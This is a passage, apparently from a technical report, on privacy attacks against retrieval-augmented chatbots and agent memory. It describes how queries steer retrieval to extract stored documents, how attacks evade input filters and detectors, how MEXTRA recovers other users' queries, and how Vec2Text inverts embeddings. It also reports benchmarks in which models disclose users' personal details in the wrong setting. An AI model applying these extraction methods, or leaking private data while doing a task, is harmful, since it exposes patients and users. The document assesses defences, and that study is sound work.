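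Removing email addresses before loading would have taken the Canva project almost no effort, and a summary of opinions about royalties doesn't need them. Canva could have replaced each address with a number and kept the matching list itself in case it wanted to follow up. The answers would still have leaked, and someone who knew the creators might have recognised a few from their country, agency size and the problems they described, but a stranger could not have written to all 571. Support tickets need more work, because people sign their messages and mention colleagues by name. If the French company had deleted only the addresses, readers could still have seen who was complaining about their hours.

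## Experiments that extract stored documents through questions

The French company's chatbot returned a whole file of support tickets in reply to a greeting. Most chatbots answer from a few passages at a time, so someone who wants the store's contents has to collect them question by question, which researchers call an extraction attack. Since 2024 they have tried it on stores of medical dialogues, company emails and novels, and have recovered from a few hundred passages out of half a million to most of a very small store.

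### Steering the search and getting text back

Each question in an extraction attack must lead the retriever to passages the attacker has not yet seen and get the model to include their contents in its answer.

Retrieval selects chunks by their similarity to the question, so repeated questions about heart failure return the same few records. To reach other records, an attacker keeps changing the topic, using random text from the web, a list of diseases, or details from earlier answers. Overlapping chunks make this easier because the last words of one chunk are also the first words of the next, so a question containing those words can retrieve the next chunk.

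Models usually summarise the passages they receive, so early attacks explicitly instructed them to repeat the passages word for word. Once models and filters began to block such requests, some researchers disguised the instruction, while others dropped it and collected facts from normal answers.

An instruction to copy the retrieved documents can interfere with retrieval, because the system embeds the instruction along with the rest of the question. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, measured this by sending 250 questions to a store of medical dialogues that returned two dialogues per question. Without an instruction, the questions retrieved 442 different dialogues, but the answers contained only 14 copied excerpts. With a short instruction, they retrieved 332 dialogues and produced 110 excerpts. A longer instruction took up so much of each question that the search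 retrieved only 266 dialogues, and the number of excerpts fell to 48.

### The attacks of 2024

Zeng and colleagues filled Chroma databases with 500,000 emails from staff of the energy company Enron and 200,000 patient-doctor dialogues from the HealthCareMagic dataset. They attacked two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. When random web text was the topic, 116 of 250 questions made GPT-3.5 copy at least 20 tokens from a stored email. Questions about particular diseases produced 148 dialogues about them. Phrases that often come before contact details produced 205 pieces of personal information, such as phone numbers, from the emails.

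The leak is serious for the people concerned, but at two emails per question, 250 questions can reach at most 500 of the store's 500,000 emails.

*RAG-Thief* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for new passages. A small language model takes each recovered chunk, writes text that might come before and after it, and bases the next questions on that text. Without knowing the store's subject, the attack recovered 51% to 54% of a medical store in 200 questions, 52% to 58% of an email store, and 69% to 73% of the opening chapters of a Harry Potter novel. The recovered chunks matched the originals almost word for word. On test apps the researchers built with OpenAI's GPTs and ByteDance's Coze, the attack recovered 71% to 89% of their stores.

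These rates are much higher than Zeng's mainly because each of the three local stores held only 100 chunks. At three chunks per question, 200 questions return 600 chunks, six times the size of the store. The Harry Potter result also makes the attack look more effective than it is, because the model that wrote the continuations had probably seen the novel in training. The medical and email results are a better guide to how well the attack works on separate private records.

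### Less leakage from the model's training data

Zeng and colleagues also found that retrieval can protect text that the model memorised in training. They used GPT-Neo, an open model whose training data included the Enron emails. Without retrieval, their questions extracted 245 email addresses from the model's memory. When the system also retrieved passages from Wikipedia, the number fell to 2. When it retrieved from another collection of emails, the questions extracted only 4 addresses from the training data, but they also extracted 20 addresses and 65 phone numbers from the store.

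The protection is weaker in a conversation. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, ran ten-turn conversations with three older open models. Retrieval reduced disclosure of memorised contact details by 74% to 83% when the system cleared the history after every turn, but by only 26% to 38% when it kept the full history. Keeping only one previous turn raised disclosure to about the full-history level. Chatbots normally keep some history because follow-up questions depend on it, so the lower range is more realistic.

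Random passages of the same length produced at least 91% of the reduction when the history was cleared, and roughly half or more of it when the full history was kept. Much of the benefit therefore comes from filling the prompt with other text. To get this benefit, an operator has to add a new store that attackers can query.

### Questions that look ordinary

In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that uses ordinary questions instead of easily recognised instructions to repeat stored text. The attacker is a normal user who knows the store's general topic, such as healthcare, but not which model or retriever the system uses. Software picks words related to the topic, avoiding those close to words that led to refusals or irrelevant answers, and has a language model turn them into natural questions. After a useful answer, it moves to a subject that is close to the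 answer but as far as possible from the question just asked.

The researchers sent 256 questions to each of five stores, which held medical dialogues, Harry Potter questions, Pokémon descriptions, legal contracts and a large general collection. They measured "extraction efficiency":

efficiency = different documents retrieved by answered questions / (k × number of questions)

On the medical store, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model, the attack scored 0.87, compared with 0.29 for RAG-Thief and 0.41 for an attack with a disguised instruction. Not knowing the topic made little difference, because the attacker could infer it by comparing the system's answers with those of an ordinary model. Under input filters, the medical score was 0.83 with the inferred topic and 0.88 with the known topic.

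Wang and colleagues describe their best efficiency score as extracting over 91% of text chunks, but the score is a share of the most documents the questions could retrieve, not of the whole store. If each question retrieves four documents, as in a related test, 256 questions can retrieve at most 1,024. The score of 0.87 for the store of 112,000 medical dialogues would then mean about 890 dialogues, or 0.8%. In the Pokémon store, which has only 1,270 entries, the score of 0.61 would mean about half.

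A document also counts as extracted if the search found it and the model did not refuse to answer, however little of it appeared in the answer. The medical answers had an average similarity of 0.71 to the retrieved dialogues, but the same model's answers to the same questions without the store scored 0.58, just because they were on the same subject. The overlap in wording rose from 0.11 to 0.28 with the store. So the answers contained stored content, but much less than a figure like 0.87 suggests.

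The extracted content was useful for copying the store. The researchers built a substitute store from the answers to 512 questions about Pokémon, and a system using it answered 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Systems using stores built with older attacks answered at most 3% correctly. This is good evidence of a risk to a company's know-how but weaker evidence about privacy, because the researchers did not count names, contact details or identifiable cases.

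They tested five kinds of defence:

- **Input filters.** Checks for bad intent and suspicious keywords, combined with a protective instruction to the model, reduced all three older attacks to zero. The new attack still scored 0.88 on the medical store.
- **Output filter.** Blocking answers whose wording overlapped too much with a retrieved document left the new attack at 0.85.
- **Detectors.** Two programs looked for suspicious sequences of questions or shifts in meaning. Set to flag 1% of innocent users by mistake, they caught 3% and 0% of the new attack, but almost all of the older ones.
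- **Irrelevant documents.** Replacing a tenth of the retrieved documents with unrelated ones reduced the Pokémon score from 0.56, with input filters, to 0.13. It also reduced the system's accuracy on normal questions from 94% to zero.
- **Noise in the search.** Randomly varying the similarity cut-off reduced efficiency from 0.93 to 0.55 on the medical store and from 0.85 to 0.75 on Harry Potter. The system also retrieved about a fifth fewer documents on both, which could make normal answers worse.

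### Separating stored facts from general knowledge

A retrieval system's answer to a question about heart failure, for example, mixes facts from the document store with information the model learned in training. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that separates the two. The attacker only needs to send the same question to the retrieval system and to an ordinary language model that cannot access the store.

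The attack splits both answers into sentences and embeds them. For each sentence from the retrieval system, it finds the most similar sentence in the ordinary answer:

S_i = max_j cos(v_i, u_j)

where v_i is the embedding of the i-th sentence from the retrieval system, and u_j that of the j-th sentence from the ordinary model. A low score suggests that the fact came from the store. Since "this drug is safe" and "this drug is unsafe" have similar embeddings, another model checks how the two sentences relate. The attack lowers the score if they contradict each other and raises it if the ordinary sentence implies the other. A small neural network then classifies each sentence from its score.

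In one example, a general question about heart failure produced an answer about "your husband", his tiredness and memory loss, and a comment by "your mother-in-law" that he would not live another year. The question had not mentioned a husband. The three sentences with these and related details scored between 0.25 and 0.47, while every general sentence scored 0.52 or more.

The researchers asked 30 questions of each of three stores. With Llama 3.1 8B, the attack identified 93.55% of the stored sentences that appeared in answers from the medical store, 95.65% for Enron emails, and 80.00% for a collection covering many subjects. With GPT-4o, the rates were 92.86%, 90.91% and 76.73%. When GPT-4o compared the two medical answers without the scoring method, it identified 65.22%.

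These percentages do not measure how much of the store leaked. Those for the first two stores match 29 out of 31 and 22 out of 23, so they may come from very small test samples, which 30 questions with 30% of the data held back for testing could well produce. The network also needs labelled examples, which the researchers labelled by looking at the retrieved passages. An outside attacker cannot see those passages and would have to train on a system of their own.

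A correctly identified sentence can also be false. The answer about the husband said that his heart function was probably "quite low", although the doctor in the stored dialogue had said that the levels were not too low. In an Enron example, the answer said that a woman called Sarah Guei was worried about losing her job. The stored email, which reads like a common type of scam, introduces her as the daughter of a murdered ruler of Ivory Coast. A retrieval system can connect a real name with an invented fact, and the result would still count as a successful attack.

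Chen and colleagues tested four defences: checking the user's intention, summarising the retrieved text, varying the similarity limit, and adding random noise to the search. The attack still identified 78% to 93% of the stored sentences that appeared in the answers. Because this percentage covers only the sentences that still leak, it would stay high even if a defence removed most private content. Chen and colleagues say that summaries and similarity limits reduce the total amount leaked, but give no figures.

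As their own defence, the researchers had the model replace identifying details and exact values with general terms. The share of answer content that was private fell from 48.27% to 9.37% on the medical store and from 51.61% to 11.90% on the emails. They judged usefulness from a single example, in which the new answer was still medically informative but also still described a patient with fatigue, swelling and a narrowed heart valve.

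### Is this person's record in the clinic's store?

Sometimes the existence of a record is itself private. Suppose an addiction clinic runs an assistant on its case files, and an employer has a copy of a letter in which an employee describes a relapse. The employer asks the assistant about details that appear only in the letter. If the answers are accurate and specific, the letter is probably in the store, which would reveal that the employee is a patient there. Mu and colleagues explain that this attack, called membership inference, works because a system tends to answer more accurately and consistently when the matching text is in its store.

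Membership inference requires the attacker to already know something about the record. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, therefore regard extraction as the stronger threat, since it can reveal documents that outsiders didn't know about. But confirming that a record is in the store may be enough for the employee to lose their job.

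Similar records can cause errors in the attack, because the system may answer well from another patient's letter even when the target record is absent. *DCMI* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) adjusted for this interference and correctly classified 94.35% of records as stored or absent in a system built on Flan-T5, an older Google model. Its score ranked a stored record above an absent one 97.42% of the time.

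Even at this accuracy, the attack can produce many false accusations. Suppose an employer checks 1,000 people, 20 of whom are patients, and the attack is wrong 5.65% of the time for patients and non-patients alike. The attack would flag about 19 patients and about 55 people who had never been to the clinic, so only about a quarter of those flagged would be patients. The attack is more dangerous when the employer already has good reason to suspect one person.

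Differential privacy would cap the attack's success by limiting how much one record can change the probability of any output. If this limit, ε, is 0.5 for each answer, an attacker who starts with even odds of guessing whether a record is in the store can be right at most e^0.5/(1 + e^0.5) of the time, or about 62%, after one question. The limits add up over several questions, so the cap rises to 92% after five, which is all the attack in *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) needs.

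### How far the results carry to real systems

The main experiments measured quite different things. This table gives one result from each.

| Experiment | Questions | Store | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 250 | 500,000 emails | A question that made the model copy at least 20 tokens | 116 questions |
| Jiang and colleagues | 200 | 100 medical chunks | A chunk recovered | 51–54% |
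| Wang and colleagues | 256 | 112,000 medical dialogues | A new document behind an answer, as a share of the most the questions could reach | 0.87 |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 | Over 100,000 medical dialogues | A stored sentence in an answer, correctly identified | 93.55% |

In all four, the researchers filled the stores with public data. This could make real attacks look harder or easier than they are. Models may have been trained on Enron emails or Harry Potter, which narrows the gap between a retrieval system and an ordinary model. Chen's attack relies on that gap, so it might work better on records that have never been public. But a company's store may contain many near-identical documents, and an attacker would waste questions on them.

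Newer models resist direct instructions to reveal stored documents much better than those of 2024. He and colleagues report that earlier attacks recovered nothing from a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Their own attack, which uses language models to refine its wording for each target, still recovered 35% of the data. Later models may resist that attack too. But refusal is little help against ordinary-looking questions, because the system is meant to answer them. In the Silent Leaks experiments, DeepSeek-V3 was as vulnerable as the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with an efficiency of 0.89 on the medical store.

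These experiments all assume that the attacker can query the system. A login keeps strangers out and links each question to an account, which may deter an employee who would have to explain a strange series of questions. A permission filter is still needed to limit what a legitimate user can retrieve. If the store includes logs or an agent's memory, the same two-step attack can also reveal what earlier users asked.

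### What the cheap defences achieve

A similarity threshold stops the retriever from returning passages that are only loosely related to the question. Zeng and colleagues tested one on the medical dialogues with Llama 2. They set it as a maximum distance between embeddings, so a lower limit is stricter. They measured answer quality by how much the wording overlapped with the real doctor's reply, on a scale from 0 to 1.

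| Maximum distance | Excerpts copied, random topics | Excerpts copied, chosen diseases | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 157 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 63 | 158 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 156 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 87 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

A limit of 0.6 almost eliminated copying in response to random topics, with little loss of answer quality. It had no real effect on questions about a chosen disease, because those questions resemble the stored dialogues as closely as a patient's own question would. On the Enron emails, the same limit reduced the number of personal details recovered through targeted questions from 116 to 33.

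*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which compared four defences against six attacks, also found that thresholds gave the strongest protection overall. They filtered out less of the Silent Leaks attack, whose questions stay close to the store's subject. Chen's threshold test is poor evidence either way, because it raised a distance limit from 0.5 to 1.0, which would normally let more passages through. Thresholds are worth having because they take so little effort, but an operator has to choose the value by testing it on the actual store. The operator should not expect a threshold to protect a patient whom the attacker can describe, since an attacker like the employer with the letter would pass almost any threshold.

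Summarising the retrieved passages before the model answers is less attractive. In Zeng's tests it reduced copied excerpts on random medical topics from 117 to 51, and recovered dialogues about chosen diseases from 89 to 41. But targeted questions to the Enron store recovered 12 personal details with or without summarising, since a summary tailored to a question about phone numbers will keep the phone number. Answer quality on the medical store fell from 0.39 to 0.13, close to the 0.10 the system scored without retrieval. Some of that drop may only reflect shorter or reworded answers, but an operator would want to check this before accepting it.

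Output filters work against copying. In the Silent Leaks tests, a filter that blocked answers with a wording overlap of 0.5 or more reduced the attack with a disguised instruction from 0.41 to 0.04 on the medical store. The ordinary-looking questions produced answers with an average overlap of 0.28, below that threshold. A stricter filter would begin to block normal answers, which also have to draw on the documents. Filters for names and phone numbers would miss the story of the husband with heart failure, because it contains neither.

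None of these experiments tested a rate limit, but the number of questions they used suggests how much one would help. The Silent Leaks attack took about 87 minutes to ask 256 questions on the Pokémon store. A limit of 50 questions a day would stretch that to six days, or less if the attacker had several accounts. Reaching all 112,000 medical dialogues at the measured efficiency would take over 32,000 questions, or almost two years at 50 a day. A rate limit is therefore an obstacle to copying a large store, but it would hardly slow Chen's attack, which used 30 questions. Someone who needs five questions to find out whether one person is a patient could still check ten people a day.

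## MEXTRA: recovering other users' queries from an agent's memory

AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions, often keep a memory of earlier requests. Each record pairs a user's request with the agent's solution, such as the code it wrote to look something up. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records and puts them in the prompt as worked examples. PatchRAG reuses corrections in much the same way, but an agent may store any solution that runs, without anyone having to correct it.

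The request alone can be sensitive, like the logged question about chemotherapy and annual leave. It can also reveal a purchase that someone would rather hide, or a plan to close a branch. Access rules on the original records don't cover the copies in the agent's memory. A clinician may be allowed to look up a patient, but the agent can later show that question to the model as an example while answering a colleague who isn't.

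### What the attack recovered

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested whether one user can recover other users' requests from an agent's memory. Its attack, MEXTRA (from "memory extraction"), requires only that the attacker can send requests to the agent and knows roughly what the agent is for.

The researchers attacked two existing agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions by writing and running code on a database of health records. The version of RAP they tested searches for and buys products in a simulated online shop. Each agent's memory held 200 records, with questions from the hospital dataset MIMIC-III for EHRAgent and from the shop simulation for RAP. EHRAgent retrieves four records per request and RAP retrieves three.

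With 30 attack queries, MEXTRA recovered 50 private queries from EHRAgent (25% of its memory) and 26 from RAP (13%). If the agent did not return everything an attack query retrieved, the researchers sent the query again, up to three times in all, so the agent's log could contain as many as 90 attempts.

| Measure | Meaning | EHRAgent | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted number | Different stored queries that reached the attacker | 50 | 26 |
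| Retrieved number | Different stored queries that the agent put in its prompts | 55 | 27 |
| Extraction efficiency | Extracted number / (attack queries × records retrieved per query) | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Complete extraction rate | Share of attack queries that returned every retrieved record | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Any extraction rate | Share of attack queries that returned at least one | 0.83 | 0.90 |

For EHRAgent, 30 attack queries that each retrieved four records could reach at most 120 records. The attack extracted 50 user queries, for a ratio of 0.42. Most of the shortfall came from repetition. The agent retrieved nearly half of the records more than once, so its prompts contained only 55 different user queries, of which 50 leaked.

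RAP is an agent that clicks and types on web pages instead of writing replies. A plain request for the stored queries recovered only 6 of them. MEXTRA recovered 26 because it made the agent deliver them through one of its ordinary actions. A filter on written answers would miss queries delivered this way.

The queries recovered from EHRAgent included questions about the sex of a patient identified by number and the length of a patient's last stay in intensive care. A stranger could do little with a patient number, but a hospital employee may be able to look it up, and clinicians using a real system might type names. Models newer than GPT-4o might reveal less, as they do in attacks on document stores.

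### Memory size, similarity and retrieval depth

RAP originally measured similarity using the cosine similarity of embeddings, which compares meanings. EHRAgent used edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The researchers tried both methods on both agents, with memories of different sizes. The table gives the number of queries extracted.

| Records in memory | EHRAgent, edit distance | EHRAgent, cosine | RAP, edit distance | RAP, cosine |
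|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 | 14 | 23 | 18 |
| 200 | 50 | 20 | 46 | 26 |
| 500 | 59 | 24 | 63 | 34 |

The paper concludes that a larger memory carries a higher risk, which is true of the total number of queries leaked. But for a fixed number of attack queries, the risk to a person whose question is in the memory falls as the memory grows. EHRAgent, retrieving records by edit distance, leaked 62% of a memory of 50 records but 12% of a memory of 500.

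Edit distance leaked more than cosine similarity at every size, probably because the attack queries are all the same request in different words. Cosine similarity keeps selecting the same records for them, while edit distance responds to changes in wording and length. Cosine similarity isn't a reliable protection, though, because an attacker who works out that the agent compares meanings can vary the subject. With 50 queries adapted in this way, RAP retrieved 84 different records instead of 35, although many of the extra ones did not reach the attacker.

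Leakage also rose on both agents as the number of records retrieved per request increased from one to five. With four or more records, RAP often failed to return all of them. The choice of embedding model made little consistent difference. RAP leaked 17 queries when it ran on Llama 3 70B and 26 when it ran on GPT-4o, but it completed only 8% of its shopping tasks with Llama, compared with about 40% with GPT-4o.

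The paper also discusses two kinds of defence but does not test them. One is to instruct the agent to refuse requests for past queries, though an attacker can disguise such requests. The other is to remove identifying details before storage.

### A separate memory for each user

In these tests, every user's requests searched the same memory. The main defense against MEXTRA is isolation, which gives each user a separate memory that only their own requests can search. Other people's records then never enter the prompt, so it makes no difference how an attacker words a request or how readily the model repeats its examples.

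For this to work, the software around the model has to enforce the boundary. In ShareMem, the system from *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, the model can decide which of a user's preferences to look up, but the software fixes whose preferences it searches. *AIM* (2026), a framework for memory in systems with several users and agents, blocks access to private entries in the retrieval index instead of relying on the model to withhold them. AIM has to classify each entry as private or shared, and the block protects only those it classifies as private.

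Isolation controls whose memory an agent searches, but not where the agent sends what it finds. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) showed that data can leave isolated memories through third-party tools that the agent uses. A malicious tool obtained 47.0% of the records with 20 opportunities and 80.0% with unlimited opportunities.

### What isolation costs a store of corrections

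Isolating each user's entries does little harm to a personal assistant, but it defeats the purpose of a shared feedback store, which is to let one person's correction help others. If only the clinician who wrote the correction about Mrs Keller can retrieve it, colleagues with similar patients don't benefit.

The ShareMem experiments give some idea of the loss. On tasks from real websites, the model Qwen 3.6-27B got 36.9% of steps right without a memory, 43.1% with a memory of its own user's experience, and 47.2% when it could also use procedures learned from other users. Across four models, sharing added 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, on average a little under a third of the total gain from memory. The test favoured sharing, because it removed each user's own experience of the website being tested.

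On both test sets that involved preferences, a version that let agents see other users' preferences as well as their procedures had a lower average score than ShareMem with all four models. This is encouraging for privacy because it suggests that most of the benefit comes from the procedures, which needn't identify anyone. However, ShareMem relies on a language model to remove personal values from the procedures, and these comparisons measured task success, not leakage.

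An operator can also choose something between full isolation and one common pool. Suppose a hospital has 40 clinicians in five teams of eight, and each clinician has written five corrections. A common pool would hold 200 entries, as many as each store in the main MEXTRA test.

| Design | Who can benefit from a correction | Colleagues' entries that one account can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
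| One store per user | Its author | None | Colleagues have to correct the same mistake again |
| One store per team | 8 clinicians | 35 | Team members can retrieve cases that don't concern them |
| Shared store with review | 40 clinicians | Only approved entries | Delay, and details that reviewers miss |
| Shared store without review | 40 clinicians | 195 | Any user can try to extract everyone's entries |

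The team store exposes each entry to seven colleagues instead of 39, but it offers little protection against those seven. Small stores leak a larger share of their contents. For example, MEXTRA recovered 31 of the 50 queries in a small EHRAgent memory. A curious colleague might well recover more than half of the team's 40 entries.

Team membership is also a crude basis for deciding who may know what. *GateMem* simulated hospitals, offices, schools and households in which people with different roles write to one memory. In a breakdown of its medical cases, many leaks involved clinicians who were not assigned to the patient, or questions that mixed up two patients. Direct requests for forbidden records caused fewer problems. In one case, a relative asked whether a patient's file was the dermatology one or the one about a sexually transmitted infection. One memory system marked its answer as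 redacted but still linked the patient to the infection file.

Adding the requester's identity and the access rules to the retrieval step reduced privacy failures, but its effect on useful answers varied. With GPT-5.4, it reduced failures to protect restricted medical information from 25.0% to 10.9% of tests, but also reduced complete answers to legitimate medical requests from 64.8% to 37.1%. In the office simulation, failures fell from 29.8% to 19.9%, while useful answers rose slightly, from 74.0% to 76.0%. An operator therefore has to test such rules on its own users' work, including requests the system should answer.

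A shared store with review offers the most benefit for the least exposure, provided that reviewers approve only rules and keep out the cases they came from. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a study of memory for several users and agents, adds that a shared memory with real users must get their consent before sharing their experience and let them inspect and delete what it learned from them. According to the study, low leakage in its tests, which used synthetic people, does not justify leaving out access control or privacy review.

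The hospital can combine these designs by keeping the case with its author and the treating team, and sharing only the reviewed rule. But it then has up to three versions to update when the guidance changes.

### Disclosure without an attacker

Isolation does not help when an assistant reveals its own user's information to the wrong person. A user might ask an assistant to write to their landlord about a lease, and the draft might mention that the user has lost their nursing licence. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, this disclosure violates privacy, even though the user willingly gave the assistant the information, because it moves the information into a setting whose norms don't allow it.

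In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They created ten synthetic people with about 147 personal details each and placed the details in the model's prompt as memories. The model had to write messages for purposes such as applying for a loan or explaining symptoms in an emergency room. A typical message required about 7 of the details, while about 84 were clearly inappropriate to include.

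The main measure, the violation rate, is the share of details that a model revealed in a wrong setting at least once across all tasks, with five attempts at each. It ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B, with GPT-5 at 25.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 44.4%. GPT-4o also left out more of the needed details than any other model tested. Its messages included only 44% of them, compared with 57% for GPT-5.

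These rates do not mean that GPT-5 revealed a quarter of a person's details in one message. After one task the figure was 0.1%. It reached 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25.1% when the model attempted each task five times. Small risks add up quickly in this way. If a detail has a 1% chance of appearing in any one message, its chance of appearing at least once in 40 messages is

1 − 0.99^40 = 0.33

GPT-5 also labelled what was appropriate, playing people with three different attitudes to privacy. Mireshghallah and colleagues used only the labels on which all three agreed. A model may still do better on a test based on its own judgement, so the comparison between GPT-5 and the other models is less reliable than the general finding.

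Some messages shared information on the wrong subject. One told a financial aid office about a change in blood pressure medication, and another told emergency room staff about a withheld bonus. More often, the model chose the right subject but included too much. GPT-5 gave the financial aid office 81.7% of the financial details it needed, along with 14.3% of the financial details it should not have received. Telling the model to be more careful reduced violations but also removed necessary details. Step-by-step reasoning reduced violations in one Qwen model with almost no loss of necessary details.

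A later study, *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested whether irrelevant memories affect a model's replies, for instance whether memories of school influence an answer about health. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53%, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen3 model. These rates are far higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation, because the researchers searched for memories and questions that would cause failures, and counted a case as a failure if any one of three replies went wrong. An unwanted reminder in a private reply is less serious than a disclosure to a landlord, but it could still embarrass someone who shares their screen or forwards the answer.

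A similarity threshold, which worked fairly well against extraction from document stores, did badly here. Raising it from 0 to 60% reduced leakage between subjects from 50% to zero, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. A memory can be relevant without resembling the question, such as an allergy when someone asks for a dinner recipe. The choice of model may matter more. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 18% of the leakage cases and 2% of the cases where memory was useful, so a model can avoid most leakage and still use helpful memories.

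Operators who adapt a model should repeat such tests afterwards. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the CIMemories test to show that training a model to be more helpful can make it worse at judging which memories to share. In one example, a model trained this way mentions an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Harmless facts that become sensitive together

Checking memories one by one cannot catch sensitive facts that emerge only when pieces of information are combined. Suppose a user tells an assistant the date of an appointment and mentions a programme code in another conversation. Later, a public directory entry shows that the code means counselling at a particular clinic. If the user then asks for a packing list for the appointment, the assistant may state that they are attending counselling at that clinic on that day.

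*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a set of 288 synthetic cases of this kind. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, six memory systems disclosed the full combination in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, although the task never required it. When the model had the complete conversation history instead, the rate was 22.9%. The lower rates partly reflect poor memory. LangMem, which had the lowest rate, supplied all the necessary facts in only 60% of trials.

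The researchers then tried five protections. These are the results for A-Mem, the memory system that disclosed the most.

| Protection | Cases disclosed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Masking personal values | 0% | 5.2% |
| Removing names and codes that link records | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Retrieving only one record | 0% | 13.2% |
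| Checking the answer before release | 0% | 27.8% |

Checking the answer appears to work best, but the checking model had each task's disclosure rules, which an operator would have to specify in practice. The rise in completed tasks also came mainly from tasks that counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal information. Removing the links between records is more practical for a store of corrections, because a dosing rule rarely needs a patient number or a code that also appears in other entries. However, it raised refusals from 7.2% to 14.1% of answers.

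A reviewer of shared corrections can miss the same problem. One entry might mention an 84-year-old patient who takes apixaban, another a patient at the Tuesday heart clinic who weighs 52 kg, and both might carry the same case number. A reviewer who sees them weeks apart could reasonably approve each one, and a later question could retrieve both. The retriever can already find the most similar existing entries, and showing them to the reviewer beside each new one would make such matches easier to spot.

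## Recovering text from stored vectors

Extraction attacks and MEXTRA both depend on getting the assistant to output stored text. Someone who copies the vector database doesn't need the assistant, but may find only lists of numbers. Some operators send a hosting company only embeddings and assume that the text is therefore safe. The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* explains that this seems reasonable because the database holds random-looking numbers and the text itself never leaves the premises.

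The assumption that stored vectors conceal their source text is wrong for short texts and doubtful for longer ones. Embedding inversion reconstructs a text from its embedding alone. It can recover a sentence word for word, and it often gets the names right even when it misses other details.

### Guess, embed, compare, revise

Nobody can simply run an embedding model backwards. But an attacker can run it forwards on a guess and see how close the result comes to the stolen vector. If e is the stolen vector and φ(x) the embedding of a text x, the attacker wants the text with the highest cosine similarity:

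x̂ = argmax over x of cos(φ(x), e)

There are far too many possible texts to try them all. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained two models to search for the answer instead. Their method, Vec2Text, has four steps:

1. The first model, trained on texts paired with their vectors, guesses a text from the stolen vector.
2. The embedding model converts the guess into a vector.
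3. The second model receives both vectors, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a revised text.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the vectors match or the revisions stop helping.

In one example, the hidden sentence said that the glass artist Nabo Gass was born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen, Germany. The first guess, with a similarity of 0.85, had the right name and country but the wrong date and town. The second had the right month and year. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

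Much of the method's accuracy comes from the comparison in step 3. After 50 rounds, a version that embedded its guesses recovered 52.0% of texts exactly, compared with 4.2% for a version that revised its guesses without this feedback.

In its best setting, Vec2Text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open model. The attack ran for 50 rounds and tracked several candidate texts at once. With a single candidate, the exact recovery rate was 40.6%. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the best rate was 60.9% on passages of about 32 tokens and 8.0% on passages averaging 81 tokens.

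An attack can expose private information without recovering the text exactly. Morris and colleagues also tested their attack on clinical notes that had been cut to 32 tokens and contained invented names. They recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the patients' full names. One reconstruction changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson" and garbled some abbreviations, but still showed that the note was about an infant on a breathing tube.

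Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the best setting and recovered 94%. They found that the attack works best on texts of the length it was trained for. A version built for 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts. The same version recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones, so the attack can recover text that has no clear meaning.

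OpenAI's default chunks of 800 tokens are far longer than the 128 tokens that Morris and colleagues tested, so word-for-word recovery of ordinary document chunks remains unproven. Feedback stores are more exposed because they also embed users' questions, which are short. PatchRAG would store the vector of a question such as "What dose of apixaban should Maria Keller take for her irregular heartbeat?", which has 75 characters and is well under 128 tokens.

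### Commercial embedding models in 2026

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, published by Elaasar and Lopes in November 2026, reports a test on texts of about this length (60 to 80 characters). They trained Vec2Text against GTR-base and two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. For each model, they tried to recover 800 texts in each of five categories. The table gives the percentage recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

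| Category | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

The health-related texts were prompts that people might type into a chatbot, selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "hospital", and none were clinical notes. Many may follow a pattern like "What are the symptoms of...", which would leave the attack little to work out except the disease. That could explain why they were the easiest to recover, although the study did not test this. A question that names a patient and a dose is less predictable.

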